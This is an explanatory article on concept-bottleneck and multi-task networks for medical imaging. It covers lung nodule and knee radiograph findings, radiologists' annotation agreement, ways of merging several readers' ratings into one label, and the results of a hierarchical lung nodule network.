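# Concept-bottleneck and multi-task models in medical imaging, and their validation against radiologists' annotations

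## Radiological findings as concepts a network can be trained to predict

Concept-bottleneck and multi-task models are neural networks that take a medical image and output a diagnosis and a list of findings that a radiologist could check on the same image. For a knee X-ray, the findings might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the diagnosis might be a grade of osteoarthritis. For a chest CT (computed tomography) scan, a three-dimensional image built from X-ray slices, the findings might be the edge and density of a lump in the lung, and the diagnosis might be cancer or no cancer. Developers usually present the findings as the explanation of the diagnosis. An ordinary image classifier outputs only the diagnosis, which it calculates using many intermediate numbers that have no clinical meaning, so a doctor has little to agree or disagree with.

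### One nodule and its findings

A pulmonary nodule is a rounded spot in the lung, at most 3 cm wide, and most are harmless. When a chest CT shows a single nodule, say 15 mm across, the radiologist measures it, because the chance of cancer rises with diameter, and then describes its appearance. *Evaluation of the solitary pulmonary nodule* (Snoeckx, Reyntiens and colleagues, 2017) lists fifteen features for this description, including texture, margin, spiculation and calcification.

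Texture here means density. A solid nodule hides the lung tissue behind it, while a ground-glass nodule is a haze through which vessels and airways remain visible. A part-solid nodule mixes the two and carries a higher risk of cancer than a solid one. Margin describes the nodule's edge. A smooth edge suggests a benign cause, though between 21% and a third of cancerous nodules have one.

A spiculated nodule has fine strands radiating from its edge into the surrounding lung. *Solitary pulmonary nodule and the surgeon* (2020) gives their length as 4 to 5 mm and attributes them to thickening and scarring where tumour cells block the lymphatic channels. Spiculation is a strong sign of malignancy, with a positive predictive value of up to 90%, but infections and scars can also produce it. Snoeckx and colleagues show the scan of a woman with two spiculated nodules in the same lobe. Surgeons removed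 both, and the larger one, which had also looked very active on a metabolic scan, was a lump left by tuberculosis.

Calcium in a nodule generally makes cancer less likely. Deposits at the nodule's centre, in layers, throughout it or in popcorn-like clumps suggest an old infection or a benign growth, whereas sparse, off-centre specks are more typical of cancer.

How much weight each finding deserves is an empirical matter. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The role of radiological imaging in differentiating malignant and benign pulmonary nodules*, examined 200 nodules for which they had a tissue diagnosis. Spiculation appeared in 70% of the 88 malignant nodules and 29% of the 112 benign ones, calcification in 12.5% and 44%. They then fitted an equation that turns four findings into a probability of cancer, P:

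ln(P / (1 − P)) = −2.347 + 0.091 × size + 1.509 × spiculated + 1.045 × lobulated − 1.687 × calcified

Size is in millimetres, and every other term is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the 15 mm nodule is spiculated, has no calcium and is not lobulated (its outline has no scalloped bulges). The right-hand side is then 0.527 and P is 63%. P would be 27% without the spiculation, and 24% with both spiculation and calcium. These percentages hold at best for nodules suspicious enough to need a biopsy or an operation, because the equation excludes the 85% of the hospital's nodule patients who were followed with imaging alone.

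### Concepts and heat maps

A concept is a finding with a clinical name that an expert can label on an image, such as spiculation or joint space narrowing. A statistic of pixel brightness that happens to predict cancer is not a concept, because no radiologist could tell from looking at the scan whether the network had got it right. A concept's value may be yes or no, or a grade, as in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung CT scans in which radiologists rated most nodule characteristics from 1 to 5. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "semantic features" for the same kind of thing.

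The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is with a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the pixels that most influence the output. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (2026) describes the basic calculation as taking the derivative of the output with respect to the input image. A pixel is highlighted if a small change in it would change the cancer score a lot. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes derivatives at the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans for local patterns), which makes the map blurrier.

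Heat maps vary considerably in quality. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps from chest X-rays that *PulmoX-Net* (2026) had classified correctly, and found that 95% overlapped at least partly with the expected region, while 9% visibly highlighted artefacts. Accurate maps are harder to produce for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 maps from a standard 3D network; 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core.

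Even better saliency maps would not name the finding they highlight. A bright area on the rim of a nodule could reflect spiculation, lobulation, or a contrast between nodule and lung that has no name, and the viewer has to decide which. A concept score such as "spiculated, 0.9" names the finding, so a radiologist can say if it is wrong, but the score alone does not show which part of the image it is based on.

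### Training a network and measuring its errors

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on images with known answers, called labels. The network computes a prediction for each image, and a second formula, the loss, measures the prediction's error against the label as a single number. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce that number, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next images. It usually passes through the whole collection many times.

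For yes/no labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is −ln(P) if the true answer is yes and −ln(1 − P) if it is no, where P is the predicted probability of yes. If the network predicts a 63% chance that a nodule is malignant, the loss is 0.46 if the nodule proves malignant and 0.99 if it proves benign. For grades, a common loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true grades. When each image has concept labels as well as a diagnosis, developers compute a loss for each and can train the network on a weighted sum. Because these losses only compare outputs with labels, they are the same whether the network predicts malignancy from the spiculation or from something else in the scan.

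Developers then test the network on images they kept out of training. For yes/no outputs, the common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The network gives each nodule a probability, and a threshold must be chosen above which a nodule counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of cancers caught against the share of benign nodules wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked malignant nodule scores higher than a randomly picked benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the data of Deng and colleagues, spiculation alone reaches 0.709 and the four-finding equation reaches 0.870, or 0.845 after correcting for the use of the same patients to build and test the equation.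 AUROC measures only the ranking, so halving all of a network's probabilities would make them badly wrong without changing its AUROC.

Errors in predicted grades are often measured by the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Lower is better, and the RMSE is in the same units as the grades. If a network is exactly right on two knees and one grade off on two others, its RMSE is √0.5, or about 0.71. Squaring makes one error of two grades count as much as four errors of one grade. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports an RMSE of about 0.42 on a four-level scale of knee arthritis, so the typical error was less than half a grade.

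### Three ways to connect findings and diagnosis

Here x is the image, c is the concepts and y is the diagnosis, and an arrow points from the network's input to what it computes. Most published designs are variants of three basic arrangements.

In a multi-task network (c ← x → y), shared layers turn the image x into a set of internal numbers, or image features, and separate outputs compute the concepts c and the diagnosis y from them. The idea is that features useful for recognising spiculation will also help to recognise cancer. But the network does not use the predicted concepts to compute the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues point out that the predicted diagnosis therefore stays the same if a radiologist overwrites a predicted concept, for example by changing "spiculated" to "smooth".

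In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), x → c → y, a concept predictor g turns the image x into concept scores c, and a diagnosis predictor f computes the diagnosis y from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The nodule equation above is a small diagnosis predictor whose concept scores come from two radiologists instead of g. A radiologist can correct a concept in a CBM and get a new diagnosis, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. However, f has no access to anything the concepts omit. For example, blood vessels converge on 49% of the malignant nodules and 26% of the benign ones in Deng and colleagues' sample, but a CBM without a concept for this has no proper way to use it. The completeness of a set of concepts is the degree to which it contains everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis.

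The remaining wiring, (x, c) → y, keeps the concepts as an input to the diagnosis and adds a side channel, a path by which image information reaches the diagnosis without passing through the concepts. The lung nodule network of Shen and colleagues has this form. It predicts margin, texture, sphericity, calcification and subtlety (how hard the nodule is to spot) in five branches, then feeds information from these branches and the shared image features into the layers that compute malignancy. A side channel often restores accuracy because it makes up for missing concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that in the extreme case the diagnosis depends on the side channel alone. The concepts would then have no effect on the diagnosis, even if they were perfectly accurate.

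### From face attributes to concept bottlenecks

The idea of recognising things by their nameable properties predates its use in radiology. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as eyeglasses, grey hair or a moustache. Their program compared the trait scores of two photographs to judge whether they showed the same person, and it cut the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% from the previous best. Online workers provided more than 125,000 labels for under $5,000. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals. They put an "attribute layer" between image and class, so their system could use these attributes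 to recognise animals for which it had no training photographs.

Neural networks trained to go directly from image to answer soon became more accurate than these systems, and Koh and colleagues think this created the impression that using nameable concepts reduces performance. A system for reading retinal scans provided strong evidence against that impression. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, describe it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. The system uses optical coherence tomography, which images the layers of the retina with near-infrared light. Its first network converts the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes of tissue, disease or artefact. A second network receives only the map and recommends one of four levels of referral, from urgent to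 observation only. The first network learned from 877 scans on which people had outlined the tissues in a few slices each, and the second from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 test patients; the two best retina specialists, working from the scan alone, erred on 6.7% and 6.8%. A network that went directly from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the intermediate map did not measurably increase the error rate. The map also made it possible to adapt the system to a new machine by retraining only the first network. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The team retrained the first network with 152 additional scans from that machine, left the second unchanged, and reduced the error rate to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients).

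This result only partly carries over to lists of findings. A tissue map records the position, shape and volume of everything it labels, which is far more than ten grades or yes/no answers can hold, so a bottleneck made of findings can lose more information. De Fauw and colleagues expected problems in fields where the map would not contain all the information needed for a diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in a 2020 paper, presenting the model as a return to a classic idea and testing it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The number of papers per year grew from two in 2020 to 50 in 2025, according to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026).

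### Whether the findings explain the diagnosis

According to Knab and colleagues, these models are appealing because their concept scores show "not just what the model predicted, but why". They say this requires a diagnosis predictor simple enough to inspect, and concepts that carry all the information about the diagnosis that the image contains. Shen and colleagues make a similar claim for their nodule network, even though it has a side channel. They write that its predicted findings help to explain the prediction of malignancy.

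A correct list of findings does not by itself show why the network reached its diagnosis. Suppose two networks both correctly output "spiculated" and "malignant" for the 15 mm nodule. In the first, the cancer score would fall sharply if the spiculation score fell. The second calculates the cancer score from the nodule's diameter and does not use the spiculation score. A radiologist who checks the findings against the scan would judge both networks correct. Whether the diagnosis depends on a finding is a question about the network's calculation, not the biology of the disease. Koh and colleagues note that a concept can be a legitimate basis for a prediction without causing the disease, as swelling might be for arthritis.

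A network's architecture partly determines whether its diagnosis depends on the concepts it predicts. A plain multi-task network has no path from concepts to diagnosis. A concept-bottleneck model (CBM) is designed to have one, but Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a "linearity problem" that causes recent CBMs to bypass the bottleneck entirely. *AnyBottle* (2026), which presents a method for building compact bottlenecks, warns that a plausible concept explanation can create unwarranted trust whether or not it is accurate. For example, a radiologist who accepts a network's "malignant" diagnosis because they can also see the spicules it reports has confirmed the finding, but may have learned nothing about what produced the diagnosis.

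## How radiologists label concepts, and how far they agree

A network learns what "spiculated" means from scans that radiologists, called readers, have rated for spiculation. Developers usually test the network against more labels from the same readers, which they treat as the correct answers, or reference standard. The readers' habits and disagreements therefore affect both the network's training and its score. The labels in many chest X-ray datasets come from written reports, but for the main public lung nodule and knee collections, readers rated the images directly.

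### Lung nodules in LIDC-IDRI

Seven academic centres and eight imaging companies built LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 CT scans from 1,010 patients. *Automatic Categorization and Scoring of Solid, Part-Solid and Non-Solid Pulmonary Nodules* reports that twelve radiologists from five centres read the scans, with four radiologists reading each one. Each reader first marked the nodules alone, separating those of at least 3 mm from smaller ones. The readers then saw one another's anonymous marks, and each gave a final opinion. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the collection, says the aim was to find as many nodules as possible without forcing the readers to agree.

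They often did not agree. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), which presents the finished collection, counts 2,669 lesions that at least one reader marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more. All four readers marked only 928 of these (35%), even after seeing each other's marks. A nodule can therefore have between one and four sets of ratings. Each reader who marked a nodule of this size outlined it and rated eight characteristics and the likelihood of malignancy:

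| Characteristic | Scale |
|---|---|
| Subtlety | from extremely subtle (1) to obvious (5) |
| Internal structure | 1 soft tissue, 2 fluid, 3 fat, 4 air |
| Calcification | 1 popcorn, 2 laminated, 3 solid, 4 non-central, 5 central, 6 absent |
| Sphericity | from linear (1) through ovoid (3) to round (5) |
| Margin | from poorly defined (1) to sharp (5) |
| Lobulation | from none (1) to marked (5) |
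| Spiculation | from none (1) to marked (5) |
| Texture | from non-solid (1) through part-solid (3) to solid (5) |
| Malignancy | from highly unlikely (1) through indeterminate (3) to highly suspicious (5) |

Calcification and internal structure are categorical, so averaging their numeric codes is meaningless. For example, the mean of the codes for "popcorn" and "central" calcification is the code for "solid". *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) leaves both characteristics out of its concept bottleneck for nodules and keeps the six graded ones.

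### Knee findings in the Osteoarthritis Initiative

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and X-rayed their knees repeatedly. Its main measure of severity is the Kellgren–Lawrence (KL) grade. *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* defines grade 0 as a normal knee, 1 as possible osteophytes (bone spurs), 2 as definite osteophytes and possibly a narrowed joint space, 3 as moderate osteophytes or definite narrowing, and 4 as large osteophytes, severe narrowing or hardened bone. The KL grade therefore combines several findings, which an atlas from the Osteoarthritis Research Society International grades one at a time. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* describes the atlas's scale for osteophytes and for joint space narrowing as running from 0 to 3. Readers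 apply it separately to the inner and outer sides of the knee.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 people, where an observation is one knee at one of five visits. The labels cover 18 findings besides the KL grade, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts and calcium in the cartilage, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training knees. The remaining ten concepts are osteophytes and sclerosis (hardened bone) at four sites each, and joint space narrowing on each side.

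Two readers assigned the KL grade, and a third stepped in if they disagreed about whether the grade was below 2 or how it had changed since an earlier visit. For other disagreements, such as grade 2 versus grade 3, the more senior reader's grade stood. Two readers also graded joint space narrowing, but only one graded the other labels.

In the OAI, the single reader graded those other findings only in people who had a KL grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers and set the missing grades to zero. A knee with KL grade 1 has possible osteophytes by definition, but its osteophyte labels may be zero because nobody graded its osteophytes. The concept labels therefore cannot separate most grade 1 knees from grade 0 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, leaving four levels in their arthritis scale instead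 of five. Setting the missing grades to zero also made some of the concept labels depend on the diagnosis label, since a person whose knees never reached grade 2 is automatically labelled as having no osteophytes or sclerosis.

### Breast lesions and BI-RADS

The standard vocabulary for breast imaging is the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). On ultrasound, a radiologist describes a mass by its shape (oval, round or irregular), its orientation (parallel to the skin or not), its margin, its echo pattern (how bright it is compared with fat) and any shadow or brightening behind it. A margin that is sharp all the way round is called circumscribed, and any other margin is described by one or more of the terms indistinct, angular, microlobulated and spiculated. The radiologist then chooses an assessment category. Category 2 is benign, 3 probably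 benign, 4 suspicious, 5 highly suggestive of malignancy, and 6 cancer already proved by biopsy.

BI-RADS is a vocabulary for describing breast lesions, so the number of images and readers depends on the dataset that uses it. Most of its descriptors are unordered categories, so developers cannot average different readers' terms for a lesion, such as "angular" and "indistinct". They can instead take a majority vote or ask the readers to agree on one term.

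### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which two readers agree overstates how well they share a concept, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader kept their own overall rate of "yes" but assigned their answers to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

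Suppose two readers look at 100 nodules. Both mark 20 as spiculated, both mark 60 as not spiculated, and they disagree on 20, ten each way. The observed agreement is 0.80. Each reader marked 30 nodules as spiculated, so the probability that both would say yes by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and that both would say no is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

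Now suppose spiculation is rarer. The readers again disagree on 20 nodules, ten each way, but both mark only 2 as spiculated and 78 as not. They still agree on 80%, but chance alone would give 79%, so kappa is only 0.05. Two studies can therefore report very different kappas for the same finding because it was much more common among one study's patients than the other's.

Weighted kappa suits grades because it counts a disagreement between 1 and 4 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two readers. Researchers often call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect.

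### Agreement on each concept

*Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* compares readers' ratings of 1,880 nodules in LIDC-IDRI. Its disagreement index is based on the average difference between readers' ratings of the same nodule, so zero means identical ratings. Readers differed most over subtlety (0.234), margin (0.223), sphericity (0.217) and malignancy (0.214). They were closer on lobulation (0.194), spiculation (0.162) and texture (0.135), and hardly differed over calcification (0.039) or internal structure (0.005).

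The last two figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the index does not correct for chance. Nearly every nodule is soft tissue, and calcification is absent in 88% of the annotations that Shen and colleagues used. A reader who marked every nodule "soft tissue" and its calcification "absent" without looking at the scan would have disagreed little with the others.

The same study also tested dividing a five-point scale into two groups. For margin, a cut between 2 and 3 gave an index of 0.169 and a cut between 3 and 4 gave 0.277, so many readers who agreed that a margin was fairly clear must have differed on whether to rate it 3 or 4. Shen and colleagues, among others, used the cut between 3 and 4.

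Kappas for lung findings come mostly from other collections of scans, and they vary widely. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, a study of lung tumours in people with an earlier cancer, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for cavitation (a hollow inside the tumour), 0.51 for spiculation, 0.42 for contour, 0.39 for density and 0.27 for lobulation. The kappa for spiculation is about the same as in the first example above, when two readers disagree on one nodule in five. *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* reports much higher agreement on solid nodules under 1 cm, with kappas of at least 0.80 for margin, spiculation and calcification and 0.77 for lobulation. The two studies had different readers and different kinds of lesion, and either could explain the gap. In both studies, readers agreed less on lobulation than on spiculation.

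Radiologists agree only moderately even on the basic type of a nodule. In *Observer variability for classification of pulmonary nodules*, eight radiologists sorted 160 nodules into solid, ground-glass and two sizes of part-solid, with a mean kappa of 0.51. Agreement tends to be lower for finer descriptions. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers agreed 81% of the time on the type of nodule, 64% on whether its margin was well defined, and 47% on the kind of well-defined margin. These are raw percentages, so agreement beyond chance was lower.

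For knees, *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* reports a weighted kappa of 0.82 between two readers for the KL grade, and 0.95 when a reader graded the same film twice. Both readers had trained on OAI films at Boston University, where the OAI's central readings were done, according to *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*. This agreement is strong, but it is for the overall grade. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* describes grading the separate findings as subjective too. The OAI labels for osteophytes and sclerosis have no second reading to compare them with, so they can't be used to measure how subjective that grading is.

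### Turning several ratings into one label

Most networks need one answer per concept, while a LIDC-IDRI nodule may have four. Researchers have resolved this in many ways, and the choice can reverse a label. Take a nodule with malignancy ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 5, whose mean is 3.25:

| Rule | Label for this nodule | Resulting dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each rating as a separate record, drop the 3s | One benign record, one malignant | 3,918 ratings |
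| Take the mean, malignant from 4 upwards | Benign | 4,252 ratings |
| Take the mean, malignant above 3, benign below | Malignant | 1,375 nodules |
| Take the mean, drop nodules within 0.5 of 3 | Dropped | 764 nodules |
| Take the median, drop nodules at 3 | Dropped | 656 nodules |

*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) uses the first rule. This preserves every opinion, but training no longer takes into account that several records describe the same nodule, and the network is trained on the same scan with contradictory labels. Suppose three of four readers call a nodule spiculated. If P is the network's predicted probability of spiculation, the average cross-entropy is −¾ ln(P) − ¼ ln(1 − P), which is smallest at P = 0.75. A score of 0.75 would mean that three in four readers would call the nodule spiculated, not that the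 spiculation is fairly marked. The study also splits the dataset by patient, which is essential because otherwise one reader's record of a nodule could be in the training set and another's in the test set.

Shen and colleagues use the second rule, giving every record of a nodule the same averaged label. Parveen and Zia use the fourth, and for the concepts they keep the mean as a score between 0 and 1. A mean preserves intermediate values but hides disagreement. Four ratings of 3 have the same mean as two 1s and two 5s, even though the readers agreed on the first nodule and split between the extremes on the second. *3D-Morphomics, Morphological Features on CT scans for lung nodule malignancy diagnosis* (2022) uses a median, which ignores a lone dissenting rating, however extreme. Ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a median of 1 and a mean of 2. A majority vote, the usual choice for categories,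 discards the minority's ratings and cannot resolve a tie. *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy degree of lung nodules* gives each nodule its most common grade on the five-point malignancy scale, and 46 of its 100 nodules come out as indeterminate.

The simplest rule is to keep one reader's annotations. *Automatic weighing attribute to retrieve similar lung cancer nodules* keeps those of whichever reader marked the most nodules in a scan. This favours readers who mark nodules more readily and discards all evidence of disagreement.

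Many of these rules also remove indeterminate nodules, which makes the test easier than clinical practice. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* cautions that leaving the 3s out of its own data should not count as an improvement in clinical reliability. The share of malignant labels also differs between rules. It is 24% under the second rule in the table and 54% under the last, which also requires that at least four readers annotated the nodule. Accuracies from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

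### Modelling the reader and the panel

In *MS‐Net*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that separating the ratings neglects what the other readers thought, and that merging them loses each reader's own opinion. Their network predicts eight concepts and two malignancy labels, one for an individual reader and one for the panel, which is the third rule in the table. Its input is a cube of the scan and one reader's outline of the nodule. The scan is the same for every reader, so the individual prediction can differ between readers only because their outlines differ. A second stage computes revised diagnoses from the eight concept predictions and both initial diagnoses.

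In training, Dai and colleagues mix the two kinds of label:

target = 0.4 × individual label + 0.6 × panel label

If the reader chose "benign" and the panel "malignant", the target is 40% benign and 60% malignant. The final network matched 88.3% of the individual labels and 92.2% of the panel labels. The second stage raised each figure by about one percentage point.

At best, this is a weak model of an individual reader. When the reader and the panel disagree, the target favours the panel, and an outline does not identify the radiologist who drew it. LIDC-IDRI does not allow much more, because the first reader in one scan's file is not necessarily the first reader in another's, as The Cancer Imaging Archive warns. Nobody can therefore use the files to learn whether a particular radiologist tends to report spicules.

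It is also unclear whether the labels described as individual are each reader's own ratings. Dai and colleagues say they are, with 1 to 3 counted as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and report 3,212 benign and 1,040 malignant records. Shen and colleagues got the same two counts from averaged ratings, which would be very unlikely if the labels varied between readers of the same nodule.

### Inconsistent spiculation and lobulation labels

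In about 100 of the first 399 LIDC-IDRI scans released, the five reading sites did not all use the same rating system for spiculation and lobulation, two of the concepts that matter most for lung cancer. The Cancer Imaging Archive states that the error still needs correcting. The current version of the collection dates from September 2020, and *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* still used it in July 2026.

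A second problem is that the documentation had the two scales backwards until March 2010. The right order is 1 for none and 5 for marked, but the tables of scales in Shen and colleagues' paper and in *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* still print 1 as marked and 5 as none. The reversal does not affect measures of disagreement, which are the same in either direction. But a developer who relied on such a table would name the outputs the wrong way round, and smooth nodules would appear as spiculated in the network's output even if the network scored well against its labels.

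Shen and colleagues could not tell which scans had the inconsistent ratings, so they left both concepts out. As a result, their network, which is meant to explain its cancer predictions, has no output for spiculation. Dai and colleagues and Parveen and Zia kept both concepts and accepted that roughly a tenth of the scans may have unreliable labels for them.

### Rated and proven malignancy

The "malignancy" label in LIDC-IDRI is usually a radiologist's suspicion. *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the readers had no clinical information and rated each nodule as if the patient were a 60-year-old male smoker. The Cancer Imaging Archive has actual diagnoses for only a limited set of patients, and no more will be added because the project has ended. These diagnoses are based on a biopsy, an operation or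 two years without growth, and some apply to the patient rather than to a particular nodule. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that 40 of 53 papers on classifying nodules as benign or malignant used LIDC-IDRI.

One study tested how much the difference between readers' ratings and biopsy results matters, using 180 solid nodules from a Shanghai hospital, 90 benign and 90 malignant on biopsy. A standard 3D network trained on the LIDC-IDRI ratings recognised 88 of the 90 cancers, but it also called 69 of the 90 benign nodules malignant. Its accuracy was 61%, though the same kind of network does well when it is both trained and tested on readers' ratings.

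Zhang and colleagues suspect that the readers leaned towards malignancy. To correct for this, they trained a second network to measure how similar two nodules are, and gave each LIDC-IDRI nodule the average label of the nodules with proven diagnoses that it most resembled. The new labels were benign for most nodules rated 3 and more than half of those rated 4. A network trained on the new labels reached 67% accuracy and made 30 false alarms instead of 69.

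The readers' bias is probably only part of the explanation. Doctors had found all 180 nodules worrying enough to biopsy, so the benign ones looked like cancer, and even a careful radiologist would have suspected many of them. The scans also came from a different hospital. A network trained on the biopsy results and tested on separate nodules reached only 62%, though it had very few training examples. Still, the experiment shows that agreement with readers' suspicions is a poor guide to accuracy on proven cancers.

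### One reader behind both labels

Malignancy ratings cause a further problem for networks that use concepts to explain their predictions. In LIDC-IDRI, the reader who rates a nodule's spiculation also rates its malignancy, probably within the same minute, and knows that spiculation is a sign of cancer. If the reader mistakes a blood vessel beside a smooth, harmless nodule for a spicule, the spiculation rating goes up, and the malignancy rating is likely to go up with it. The two wrong labels then add a case to the training data in which spiculation goes with malignancy. Averaging four readers' ratings reduces such errors only if the readers make different ones, so it doesn't correct for a rule of thumb that all four learned in their medical training.

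The concept and diagnosis labels therefore correlate both because cancers tend to be spiculated and because radiologists tend to rate spiculated nodules as malignant. Shen and colleagues cite work by Hancock and Magnan in which a program predicted malignancy accurately from the readers' other ratings alone. If biopsy had confirmed the malignancy labels, this would show that the concepts carry most of the information about the disease. Because the labels are radiologists' ratings, it may only show that the readers were consistent with themselves. A concept bottleneck can thus appear to lose almost nothing by discarding the image, because the label it predicts came from someone who was thinking in the same concepts.

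The knee labels have a similar link by design, because the KL grade is defined in terms of osteophytes, narrowing and sclerosis. Good grades for these findings should therefore predict the KL grade almost completely, and the zeros for people without arthritis strengthen the link. In breast imaging, the radiologist who describes a mass as irregular and spiculated also picks its BI-RADS category.

A biopsy result breaks this connection because it does not depend on the reader's opinion of the image. Some of the spiculated nodules in Deng and colleagues' sample proved benign. Without the tissue results, readers would probably have rated many of these benign nodules as suspicious, making spiculation look like a more reliable sign of cancer than it is.

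## Networks that predict concepts beside the diagnosis

Radiologists' ratings of margin, texture and other findings give developers several labels for each image instead of one. The most direct way to use these labels is to train a multi-task network to predict the concepts and the diagnosis together. Developers hope this will make the diagnosis more accurate as well as explain it.

### Shared layers, branches and a weighted loss

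The shared layers of a multi-task network turn the image into a list of features, h. Each concept has its own branch, a short stack of layers that computes one concept score from h, such as the probability that a nodule is spiculated. Another branch computes the probability of cancer from h. During training, the program adds up the errors of all the branches:

L = L_y + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₖLₖ

L_y is the loss for the diagnosis, L₁ to Lₖ are the losses for the k concepts, and each λ is the weight the developers choose for a concept's loss. Suppose the network gives the 15 mm nodule a 63% chance of being malignant, a 90% chance of being spiculated and a 40% chance of containing calcium. If the nodule is in fact malignant, spiculated and free of calcium, the three cross-entropies are 0.46, 0.11 and 0.51. With both λs at 0.5, the total loss is 0.46 + 0.5 × (0.11 + 0.51), or 0.77.

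The weights in the spiculation branch affect only the spiculation loss, so training adjusts them using only the spiculation labels. The weights in the shared layers affect every term of the loss, so training adjusts them to reduce the total.

Predicting concepts as well can improve the diagnosis because a yes/no diagnosis carries little information about a scan. With only a few hundred patients, a network can often find the right answers from accidental patterns, such as the grain of one hospital's scanner, that don't help with new patients. A pattern that helps to predict margin, texture and calcification as well as cancer is less likely to be an accident. But the tasks can also compete. If the weights on the concept losses (the λs) are too large, the shared layers will mostly learn to predict the concepts, and the diagnosis will be less accurate.

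### A hierarchical network for lung nodules

The network of Shen and colleagues is an early example for lung CT, with unusually detailed results. Its input is a 40 mm cube of the scan, centred on the nodule. The cube is the same size for every nodule, so the input preserves differences in nodule size. Four convolutional layers extract shared features, from which each of the five concept branches predicts a yes/no label.

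The layer that computes malignancy receives the shared features and the output of an inner layer from each concept branch. Shen and colleagues chose an inner layer because the last one is more specialised for its own concept. The final concept scores are therefore not used to compute the diagnosis.

Most labels in the dataset are imbalanced, so the loss gives the rarer class more weight. Benign records outnumber malignant ones by about three to one, so an error on a malignant nodule counts about three times as much. Shen and colleagues trained the network four times, each time testing it on a different quarter of the nodules. For each test, they kept the version with the lowest malignancy loss on a separate validation set, without considering concept accuracy.

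For comparison, they trained the same network without the concept branches. The mean AUROC for malignancy was 0.847 without the concepts and 0.856 with them. Adding the concepts also raised sensitivity (the share of malignant nodules correctly recognised) from 0.668 to 0.705 at the same specificity (the share of benign nodules correctly recognised) of 0.889. AUROC was higher with the concepts in all four tests, by 0.006 to 0.012, and a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.005. That p-value is probably too low, because the t-test used only four differences and the four training sets overlap. The gain is also small compared with the variation between tests, as the full network's AUROC ranged from 0.813 to 0.878.

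The concept predictions varied far more in quality:

| Concept | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.930 | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Texture | 0.850 | 83.4% | 87.8% |
| Subtlety | 0.803 | 71.9% | 63.1% |
| Margin | 0.776 | 72.5% | 61.4% |
| Sphericity | 0.568 | 55.2% | 54.2% |

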